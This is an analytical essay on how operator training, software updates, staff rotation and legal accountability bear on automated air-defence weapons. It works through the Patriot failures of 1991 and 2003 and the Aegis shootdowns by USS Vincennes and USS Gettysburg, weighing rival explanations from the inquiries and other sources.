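The directive's focus on machines rather than operators is most lopsided in its rules for software updates. After a change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work and identify any new "operating states", a broad term for the conditions the system can be in, which would include a new firing mode. Each new or revised state gets its own tests, as the Pentagon's chief of operational testing directs. If the update changes how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need retesting.

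An operator needs much of this information to avoid mode errors. But the directive does not require testers to pass it on to crews, or crews to retrain or requalify after an update. The general duty to review training periodically might make up for this, but it has no deadline. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms triggers a new senior review, which includes a check on training, but only for weapons already subject to senior review. Patriot's mid-2000s software build, which demanded more of crews than the training standard provided, would probably not have triggered this review.

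The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons quickly to correct unintended behaviour. A crew that doesn't learn of a correction may keep compensating for a fault that no longer exists, though leaving a known fault in place would be worse.

In civil aviation, the American regulator grades the differences between versions of an airliner from A to E. Level A requires only self-study, such as reading a bulletin. Level E requires training in a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and the pilot generally needs a new qualification. An army could grade weapon updates in the same way. A new map colour would require a note to crews, while a change in what automatic mode will shoot at would require simulator time and a new test. The grading would have to be quick, because some AI developers retrain their models every few weeks.

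### Staff rotation

A certificate shows that a crew met the standard on a particular day, regardless of how long the crew has worked with the weapon, and the directive sets no minimum time in the post. Every crew could therefore hold a valid certificate even if, as Hawley complains, the Army moves people out of the control station before they become truly proficient.

Longer postings can make crews more proficient without extra classroom training. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose operators need a year at the console to become proficient and leave after two years, with arrivals spread evenly over time. At any moment, half of the operators are proficient. If the Army pairs them at random, a quarter of its two-person crews have two proficient members and another quarter have none. Three-year postings would raise the share of fully proficient crews to about 44% and cut the share with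 no proficient member to about 11%.

Commanders could also pair each newcomer with an experienced operator. With two-year postings, every crew would then have one proficient member, but none would have two. Armies move people regularly because officers need varied experience for promotion and somebody has to fill unpopular posts overseas. Longer postings at the console would give operators less of the experience they need for promotion, so the Army might have to reward them for staying.

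### Who answers for an untrained operator's mistake

Directive 3000.09 makes the services responsible for training operators, and operators responsible for using the weapon "with appropriate care" and within the law of war. An operator may be unable to do this because the service did not train them adequately.

An operator might shoot down an airliner because nobody taught the crew that the software can mistake an aircraft for a missile. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes that intent. Because the operator believed the target was a missile, they would probably not be guilty, even if better training would have prevented the mistake.

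Some judges have applied a lower standard. In the Galić case (2003), a trial chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence cannot. That standard might cover an operator who knew that the software confused aircraft with missiles, doubted the label and fired without checking. It would be hard to apply to an operator who had never heard of the problem, so ignorance of the weapon tends to protect operators from conviction.

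The operator's unfamiliarity with the system may protect the commander too. Commanders can be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. If the operator committed no crime, the commander is not liable on this basis. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally and criminally at fault, for instance by knowingly putting an untrained crew in charge of a weapon under a busy air route. Campaigners for a treaty call this an accountability gap. The usual reply is that the state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces and can owe compensation, whether or not any individual is guilty. Compensation may help the victims' families, but it puts little pressure on an officer who shortens a training course.

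National military law can punish lesser faults. American courts-martial, for example, can punish dereliction of duty that results from simple neglect. But the U.S. *Manual for Courts-Martial* excludes ineptitude, and gives the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify. An operator who paid attention throughout a poor course would seem to deserve the same protection, but not one who skipped it. National law also governs most friendly fire, because the law of war mainly protects civilians and enemies who are out of the fight. The penalty for friendly fire may be no more than a reprimand.

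In any of these proceedings, a court would want to know what the operator had been taught. A certificate recording only that the operator completed training could count against them, because it suggests competence. The defence would need the syllabus and the test results to show that the course never covered the fault.

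## Patriot missile accidents in 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the first Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a U.S. Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding Dhahran's air base did not fire at the missile. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Before each accident, someone in the Army knew something about the system's behaviour that the crews needed to know but were not told.

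### Dhahran: a warning without a number

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, attributes the failure at Dhahran to an arithmetic error. When Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it should be a moment later. The software then processes only the radar signals from that small region, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the software confirms it as a Scud.

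Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, which the computer converted to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits, so each tick came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so its time was wrong by about a third of a second. At a Scud's speed, that error put the range gate 687 metres off target.

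The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after a battery had run for eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and the system loses a Scud once it reaches 50%, so a battery could run for only about 20 hours before it failed to track one. Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for so long, because Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place.

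Army officials corrected the software, and on 21 February 1991 they warned crews that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting. They did not specify a length of time because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after a Patriot battery there failed to intercept a Scud missile.

A crew could have cleared the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day. Although the root cause was a software fault, a crew that fully understood the system would probably have prevented the accident, though a crew expecting Scuds might still have hesitated to shut it down for even a minute. It would be unfair to call this the operators' error, because the warning they received gave them no way to work out how long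 the system could safely run.

American commanders had also decided not to use portable data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Army therefore depended on Israeli recordings to find out how the Patriot behaved.

### Twelve years of practice on missiles

The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 war. Hawley writes that it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. That training concentrated on ballistic missiles. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of this.

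There were warnings before the invasion. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and there were more simulated attacks on friendly forces in April 2002. Hawley had also written an unpublished paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automatic mode. According to Hawley, one of the Army's investigators later said that it "predicted everything that happened". The exercises are better evidence that the Army had reason to worry, because Hawley is the source for this praise of Hawley's own paper, and a paper that lists many possible errors will look prophetic when one of them occurs.

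The crews' training was also a poor match for the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, but they were not supposed to shoot at aircraft.

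Because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles, even a very accurate system could produce mostly false missile symbols. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, a rate invented here for illustration, it would show 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about four out of five missile symbols would be friendly aircraft. In a heavy missile attack, the situation for which the board thought Patriot's automatic operation was suited, nearly every missile symbol would be real and trusting the software would make sense.

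### The Tornado, 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first shootdown. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew tested its encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working, and a British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered a single IFF challenge during the flight. It concluded that the most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the crew did not know anything was wrong.

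Shortly before 2:48 a.m. local time (still 22 March in London, hence the date in some accounts), the Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF and got no reply. They fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both airmen instantly.

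The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds. One figure may, for example, count the time since the symbol appeared and the other the time left before the crew had to fire. The difference matters because a crew can look for more information in a minute but can do little except follow its drill in ten seconds.

The inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have prevented the accident. An operator who knew that a descending aircraft could briefly look like a missile would have had a good reason to hold fire for a few more seconds. The crew were fully trained by the Army's standard, but their training had covered generic threats and left out the specific threats from Iraq and how to spot a false alarm.

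The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a Tornado whose IFF had lost all power presumably could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

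A day later, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16. Government Executive reported that the Patriot crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover. The Defense Science Board counts a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted every target checked again before Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, which prevented launches.

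Patriot crews had good reason to be wary of their screens before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that a television crew embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait saw the battalion's radars repeatedly show missiles that did not exist. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted "Don't shoot!" because the system had misidentified a Navy F/A-18 as a missile. Raytheon's training equipment could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them. A battery in Jordan had already had the same trouble, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

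U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, released a summary of its inquiry into the second shootdown in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) sets out its main findings. Riggs had left the battalion by 2 April but pieced together further details from unnamed Army sources. Combined with Hawley's account of the order, they give this sequence:

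1. Just after midnight, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for a ballistic missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also recorded it as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile too. Its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the battery's own position.
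3. An officer at the command centre, the tactical director, ordered the launchers to ready.
4. Two missiles launched automatically. The battery's operators could have called up the target's speed, which might have shown that it was too slow for a missile, but the launch came before anybody checked.
5. The missiles destroyed the F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The crews' screens showed that they had destroyed a ballistic missile, and they were euphoric.

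The crews had become "increasingly confident" because two batteries and the command centre all agreed. But agreement is strong evidence only if the sources make mistakes independently. If each of two radars shows a false missile 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will do so at once only 0.01% of the time. If the same interference or software fault affects both, they could do so close to 1% of the time. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software and shared their tracks, so the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

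It is also unclear what the crews were tracking. According to Central Command, they mistook the aircraft for a missile. In 2017, Hawley said instead that radar interference had created a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile there, locked on to the F/A-18. Yet Hawley's 2007 report had described the aircraft itself as misclassified. A quick look at the track's speed could have exposed the error if the track was the aircraft, but a false track might have shown a speed plausible for a missile.

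Better records might have settled this. But Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

### An order with two meanings

The order to bring the launchers to ready did different things depending on the battery's mode.

| Mode | Launchers | What happens when the software identifies a missile to engage |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | The first available launcher fires unless somebody stops it |
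| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator's authorisation |

In semi-automatic mode, the order is a sensible precaution that saves time if the crew decides to fire, without committing them to firing. Hawley believes the tactical director intended nothing more. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and only the standby setting prevented a launch. Commanders had added this safeguard after the Tornado shootdown, and it meant that an order normally used for routine preparation would now cause a launch. The safeguard had been in use for only about ten days.

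Hawley leaves open whether the tactical director did not know this or forgot it. If the officer did not know, it may have been because he or she was unaware that a ready launcher would fire in automatic mode, which would be an unfamiliarity error. Or the officer may have understood the rule but not realised that the batteries were in automatic mode that night, which would be a failure to keep track of the situation. The knowledge may also have been inert, as with Sarter and Woods's airline pilots, who knew a rule but failed to apply it.

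Investigators could have narrowed down the explanation by asking tactical directors from other battalions what the same order would do, before telling them about the accident. If most of them had got it wrong, the explanation would be poor training or a confusing procedure, whereas pressure or a lapse would be more likely if nearly all had got it right. Hawley does not mention such a test.

Accounts differ on whether a mode error caused the launch. Riggs's sources support Hawley's account that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. But according to the Washington Post's version of the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a third version, from a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire "without independent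 scrutiny". In both of these versions, someone meant to fire, and the error was believing the screen. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, which gives Hawley's version some weight. Even so, a tactical director who understood the modes might have believed the same screen and ordered the launch a few seconds later.

### What the inquiries found about training

The Army's full inquiry reports are classified, so most of what the public knows about their findings on training comes from extracts that Hawley published. The Army's board criticised the rote drills and a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", and judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the control stations and battalion command centres, where firing decisions were made.

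The RAF inquiry reached similar conclusions. It found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it listed this training among the causes of the Tornado's loss. Its findings are useful but not fully independent support, because the British and American investigators shared their evidence.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory then studied what had led to the Patriot accidents. It blamed what it called undisciplined automation, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to catch the mistakes. It also blamed the crews' excessive trust in the resulting system. The Army had assumed that operators would compensate for the software's known misclassifications, but nobody had tested whether they could.

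But Hawley's claim that crews did not expect Patriot to confuse an aircraft with a missile may be too simple. Riggs shows that at least one battalion had seen it happen before the war. Its soldiers knew that the system produced false missile tracks and were struggling to tell them from real ones. According to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April did not look like any false track they had seen. The operators still needed to know what Patriot's mistakes looked like, and apparently neither the Army nor Raytheon could yet tell them.

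### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. This 18% friendly-fire rate prompted the general in charge of air defence to ask for the laboratory's study. The three deaths justified an inquiry, but 11 targets are too few to give a reliable rate.

With only 11 engagements, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying friendly-fire rate runs from about 2% to 52%. Even if the true rate had been 5%, the chance of two or more friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements would have been about one in ten. If the Patriot crew had not fired on the Tornado, the observed rate would have been one in ten.

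The error rate also depends on what the shootdowns are measured against. Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. Neither this rate nor the official 18% counts the occasions when operators correctly held fire, although operators are there to prevent bad launches. If crews had stopped 50 false engagements and missed two, the official rate would still be 18%. It therefore does not measure how well they supervised the system, let alone how much of the problem was due to training.

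The Defense Science Board counted eight of the other nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the attacking missiles did any damage. A crew that had learned to doubt every missile symbol might have held fire on the Tornado but also let one of these missiles through.

### Rival explanations

The IFF failure is the most obvious explanation for the loss of the Tornado, but it is incomplete. The RAF inquiry concluded that a reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented both the classification and the launch. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command also stressed this fault. But the Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many exercises before the war. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply, getting no reply is weak evidence that an aircraft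 is hostile, and a crew that knew this should have treated it as such. IFF explains even less about the loss of the F/A-18 if Hawley is right that the track was a phantom, because there would have been no transponder there to answer a challenge.

The classification software contributed to both accidents. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. If the software had not displayed the wrong symbol, neither crew would have had a target. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's review had confirmed the system performed as designed. That may well be true, but the board also found that the design was poorly suited to the war.

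The RAF inquiry also blamed the rules of engagement, because they let a crew fire in self-defence based on a classification that could easily be wrong. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon chief weapons tester, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if crews could not tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed much more restrictive rules. Requiring approval from outside the battery might have saved the Tornado, if the crew could have reached anybody in time. This requirement is harder to apply to ballistic missiles, because they can hit before the crew gets approval.

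There is less evidence about the interface. The Defense Science Board listed Patriot's displays among the features poorly suited to the war. In Riggs's account, operators had to press a separate button to see the data that could distinguish an aircraft from a missile. Displaying an object's speed beside its symbol would have helped even a badly trained crew, though it would not have shown the tactical director what mode the batteries were in.

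The best evidence on training may come from crews who did not fire. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down the F/A-18, another battery's screen relabeled the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs, the officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. Both batteries belonged to the same Army and had the same kind of equipment, so neither the software nor the standard training course made a shootdown inevitable. But the southern battery was further from the front and had more time, which could explain the whole difference.

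The next day, the screen of the battery that had fired showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was authorised to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Sources told Riggs that the tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The crew had the same equipment and training as the day before, and only their view of the system had changed. This comes close to a natural experiment on the value of knowing a system's faults, although it rests on anonymous sources and a single crew. It is also not clear that the officers had learned to tell false tracks from real ones. They may have stopped believing any of them, which would have been disastrous if one had been a missile.

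A working IFF, narrower classification criteria or a more patient crew would each probably have prevented the shootdown of the Tornado, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Unfamiliarity helps to explain why the operators did not catch the system's errors, but it did not cause those errors. The evidence from the F/A-18 case is weaker because the accounts disagree about both the track and the order. The Defense Science Board, which had access to classified briefings, warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

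### Who took the blame

The Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had, in Hawley's view, done what the Army trained them to do. The recommendation seems not to have been followed, because a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The American Forces Press Service also reported no disciplinary action against the crew that shot down the Tornado, whom investigators cleared of negligence.

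Hawley was objecting to what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

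The proposed reprimand fits this argument. It was aimed at the tactical director, who had seconds to overrule two batteries and a computer, rather than at the people who had years to choose the classification criteria and plan the training they shortened. The Tornado's crew were also blamed. Riggs heard soldiers being told that the accident was the dead airmen's fault, and news reports claimed that the crew had not switched on their IFF. The RAF inquiry rejected this.

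The official outcome fits Elish's argument less well, because nobody was disciplined and the inquiries criticised the software, the rules and the training at length. The argument is still a useful caution against blaming poor training. That explanation is kinder to the crew than a finding of negligence, and it moves responsibility up to the Army, but it still describes the problem as something the operator lacked, when the software had labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile.

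### What the Army changed

The first change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval first, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

The Army later fixed the problem with the launchers. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, that prevents the system from engaging a target until an operator explicitly agrees. Crews no longer had to use standby as an improvised safety catch, so an order to ready the launchers would not fire them while Weapon Safe was on. This is a better remedy for a mode error than a reminder in class, because it also protects an officer who knows the rule but forgets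 it. Crews still needed training, however. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each design change altered how crews used the system, and so created something new to teach.

Hawley reported in 2017 that crews were by then practising situations like those of 2003 and learning how to question the system's classifications. The Army had also added more oversight of decisions to fire. It had accepted that Patriot was not always right, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change.

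Much remained uncorrected. Courses were not much longer, and most of the new material was simply added to the old curriculum. Crews still moved on too soon. The laboratory's multi-year effort to reform the training persuaded units to buy new equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when tests of new software departed from the script. After one such test, the Pentagon's chief tester reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Evaluators had said the same about the software of the mid-2000s.

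There is less public evidence from after 2017. Brookings cites an Army manual, in force about 17 years after the Tornado was lost, under which crews may engage aircraft only in semi-automatic mode (termed "manual" there). Crews can choose either mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. This sensibly keeps automation for the targets that leave people the least time, but it depends on the software to identify aircraft correctly. In 2003 the crews' screens showed an anti-radiation missile in one case and a ballistic missile in the other, so both crews could still have been in automatic mode under the newer rule.

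## Warship air defence: USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

The usual lesson of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns is that crews trusted their system too much. Crews using the U.S. Navy's Aegis combat system, a similar weapon, have shot down the wrong aircraft at least twice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner, although the ship's computers had tracked it correctly. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed an American fighter while the equipment that should have identified the fighter was failing.

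### What Aegis automates

Aegis combines a powerful radar, missiles, and computers that track everything the radar detects. The crew works at consoles in the ship's combat information centre. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Aegis with Patriot function by function and finds them very similar.

An Aegis crew automates tasks by switching on "doctrines", rules that apply within limits the crew sets. One doctrine sends IFF challenges to every aircraft in an area. Another labels aircraft as friendly, unknown or hostile based on their position, speed, course and IFF replies. A third removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather. The crew can also have Aegis identify threats but leave firing to an operator, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Under a doctrine called Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself unless someone stops it, as in Patriot's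 automatic mode.

In both accidents, a captain decided to fire. The errors were about what the target was, and on Vincennes they came mostly from people.

### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes later, two missiles from Vincennes destroyed the airliner, killing some 290 people. The ship's crew thought it was an F-14, a type of fighter that Iran had moved to Bandar Abbas the week before.

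Tapes from the USS Vincennes recorded what Aegis tracked and which buttons many of the operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the tapes with what the crew reported.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III only, which both civil and military aircraft use | Also Mode II, a military mode, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
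| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |

The F-14 report probably began with a quirk of the IFF equipment. An operator selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the IFF unit displayed replies only from a certain range, which did not follow the selected aircraft unless the operator changed it by hand. The operator left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the unit may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced a possible F-14.

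This could be an unfamiliarity error. An operator who knew how the unit worked, and remembered it in time, would have had good reason to doubt the reply. The inquiry does not establish whether this operator had never learned how it worked or forgot during the battle. Its recommendations cover both possibilities. It asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF range follow the selected aircraft, and to review how it trained IFF operators.

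The altitude error is harder to explain. Reports to the captain were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began calling out repeatedly that it was descending, and three other crew members later supported this. The petty officer's console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. The inquiry also thought that the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. More knowledge of Aegis would not obviously have prevented either mistake, because the petty officer was qualified for the post and had been reading the same display correctly a minute earlier.

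### Track numbers and displays

The airliner's track number changed during the flight. Vincennes first tracked it as 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the ships' data link as 4131, and Vincennes adopted that number. A few minutes later, a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. The tapes show that someone at a console called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots.

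That is very close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner, and about 60 knots more than Aegis recorded for it. Somebody may have read the wrong aircraft's data. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no other aircraft had the number 4131, but a person could still have called up the old number. The case for this explanation is thin, since the console would also have shown a range of 110 miles, and the inquiry does not say that the strike aircraft was descending.

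The ship's large screens, the most prominent display in the room, made the crew's errors harder to catch. One operator mistakenly labelled the airliner's track "F-14" on them. The screens also showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but they could not show its altitude in real time. The altitude, which might have corrected the mistake, was in a block of text on the individual consoles.

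The large screen also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 miles wide. The captain was suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre, but it was well inside the corridor. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

The official reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the captain still faced an unidentified aircraft that was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. A local order had also told ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which would have put the airliner under suspicion even if the crew had made no mistakes.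 Crist had this order corrected.

### Was it overtrust?

The Vincennes crew's misplaced trust was in colleagues rather than in Aegis. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information, which suggests that more scepticism about the system would not have helped. The senior air-defence officer passed on his colleagues' report that the aircraft was descending without checking the nearby console, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them."

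This was also not algorithm aversion, because nobody considered the computer's data and rejected it. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the flight as civilian, which would make the crew's failure look more like defiance. But Crowe wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis had recorded a climb and an IFF mode that a fighter could also use. These pointed to an airliner, but a person had to draw that conclusion.

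The IFF operator's error does look like overtrust, because the operator believed a machine's reading without asking where the signal came from. A general instruction to trust the equipment less might have helped at that console, but would have made things worse at the console showing the right altitude. The crew needed to know which readings were dependable and needed time to look at them.

Vincennes had little time. The captain learned of a possible threat less than four minutes before deciding to fire, and was still busy with the gunboats. A gun had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the consoles. Sides, which did not have Aegis, was outside the gunfight. One officer there judged the aircraft no threat, and others recalled taking it for a civilian flight. The comparison suggests that workload mattered more than how advanced the equipment was, though the airliner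 was also not flying towards Sides.

The crew's preparation also had gaps, although the inquiry judged the ship adequately trained. Vincennes deployed at short notice and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. In another exercise, the crew had to distinguish 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic and relied mainly on encrypted military IFF. Airliners do not carry that equipment, so the exercise was poor practice for recognising an airliner. The inquiry wanted future exercises to include drones that flew like airliners.

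The officer at the ship's air-warfare console had not finished qualifying for the post. Shortly before launch, the officer repeatedly pressed "engage" or "assign" in response to an Aegis prompt to choose a weapon, and the same prompt kept reappearing. These mistakes were the clearest sign of unfamiliarity, but they seem to have had little effect on the outcome, other than perhaps delaying the missiles.

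The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators faulted one officer for not verifying information before passing it to the captain. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the mild censure that Central Command had issued.

### Gettysburg and the failing IFF

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had responded to American air strikes with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. As F/A-18 Super Hornets returned to the carrier, Gettysburg's crew mistook two of them for Houthi missiles and fired a missile at each, about a minute apart. The first destroyed one jet after its two airmen ejected, and the second passed a plane length or two behind the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes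 of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment problems. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had worked badly for weeks. The IFF system kept failing in several ways, sometimes displaying old replies and sometimes not showing replies to Mode 5, a secure military mode. The ship had also cut back its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shootings. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

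The people on duty did not know that IFF was failing. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over in the combat information centre as the jets were returning, and its members saw the jets as unknown contacts. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Several of the crew told investigators that the ship's IFF failed often, but the new shift did not know its current condition. This is an unfamiliarity error in the sense that their mental model was out of date. A longer course on Aegis would not have corrected it, because even a sailor who knows exactly how IFF works and every way it can fail still needs someone to report that it is currently failing.

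Suppose, for illustration, that 20 friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile, and that missiles never answer IFF. If IFF is working and misses 2% of friendly aircraft, a contact that does not answer has about a 71% chance of being a missile. If IFF is failing and misses 70% of them, the chance is about 7%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who does not know the condition of the equipment can reason correctly and still badly misjudge the chance that the contact is a missile.

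### Sorting out the causes

Several other things went wrong at the same time, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | What happened | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment faults | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable | Repairs and software fixes |
| Not knowing the system's condition | The new shift assumed that both were working | A better handover, or a warning on the screen |
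| Poor communication | The air-defence briefing did not reach every unit, and aircrews got conflicting information from the two ships | Joint planning and practice |
| The captain's decision | The ship fired despite other signs that the jets were friendly | Another check before firing |

If the IFF had worked, the new shift's lack of good information would have mattered much less. But other ships had the same problem, which a Navy officer told reporters was "across the board", so the fault alone does not explain why Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft.

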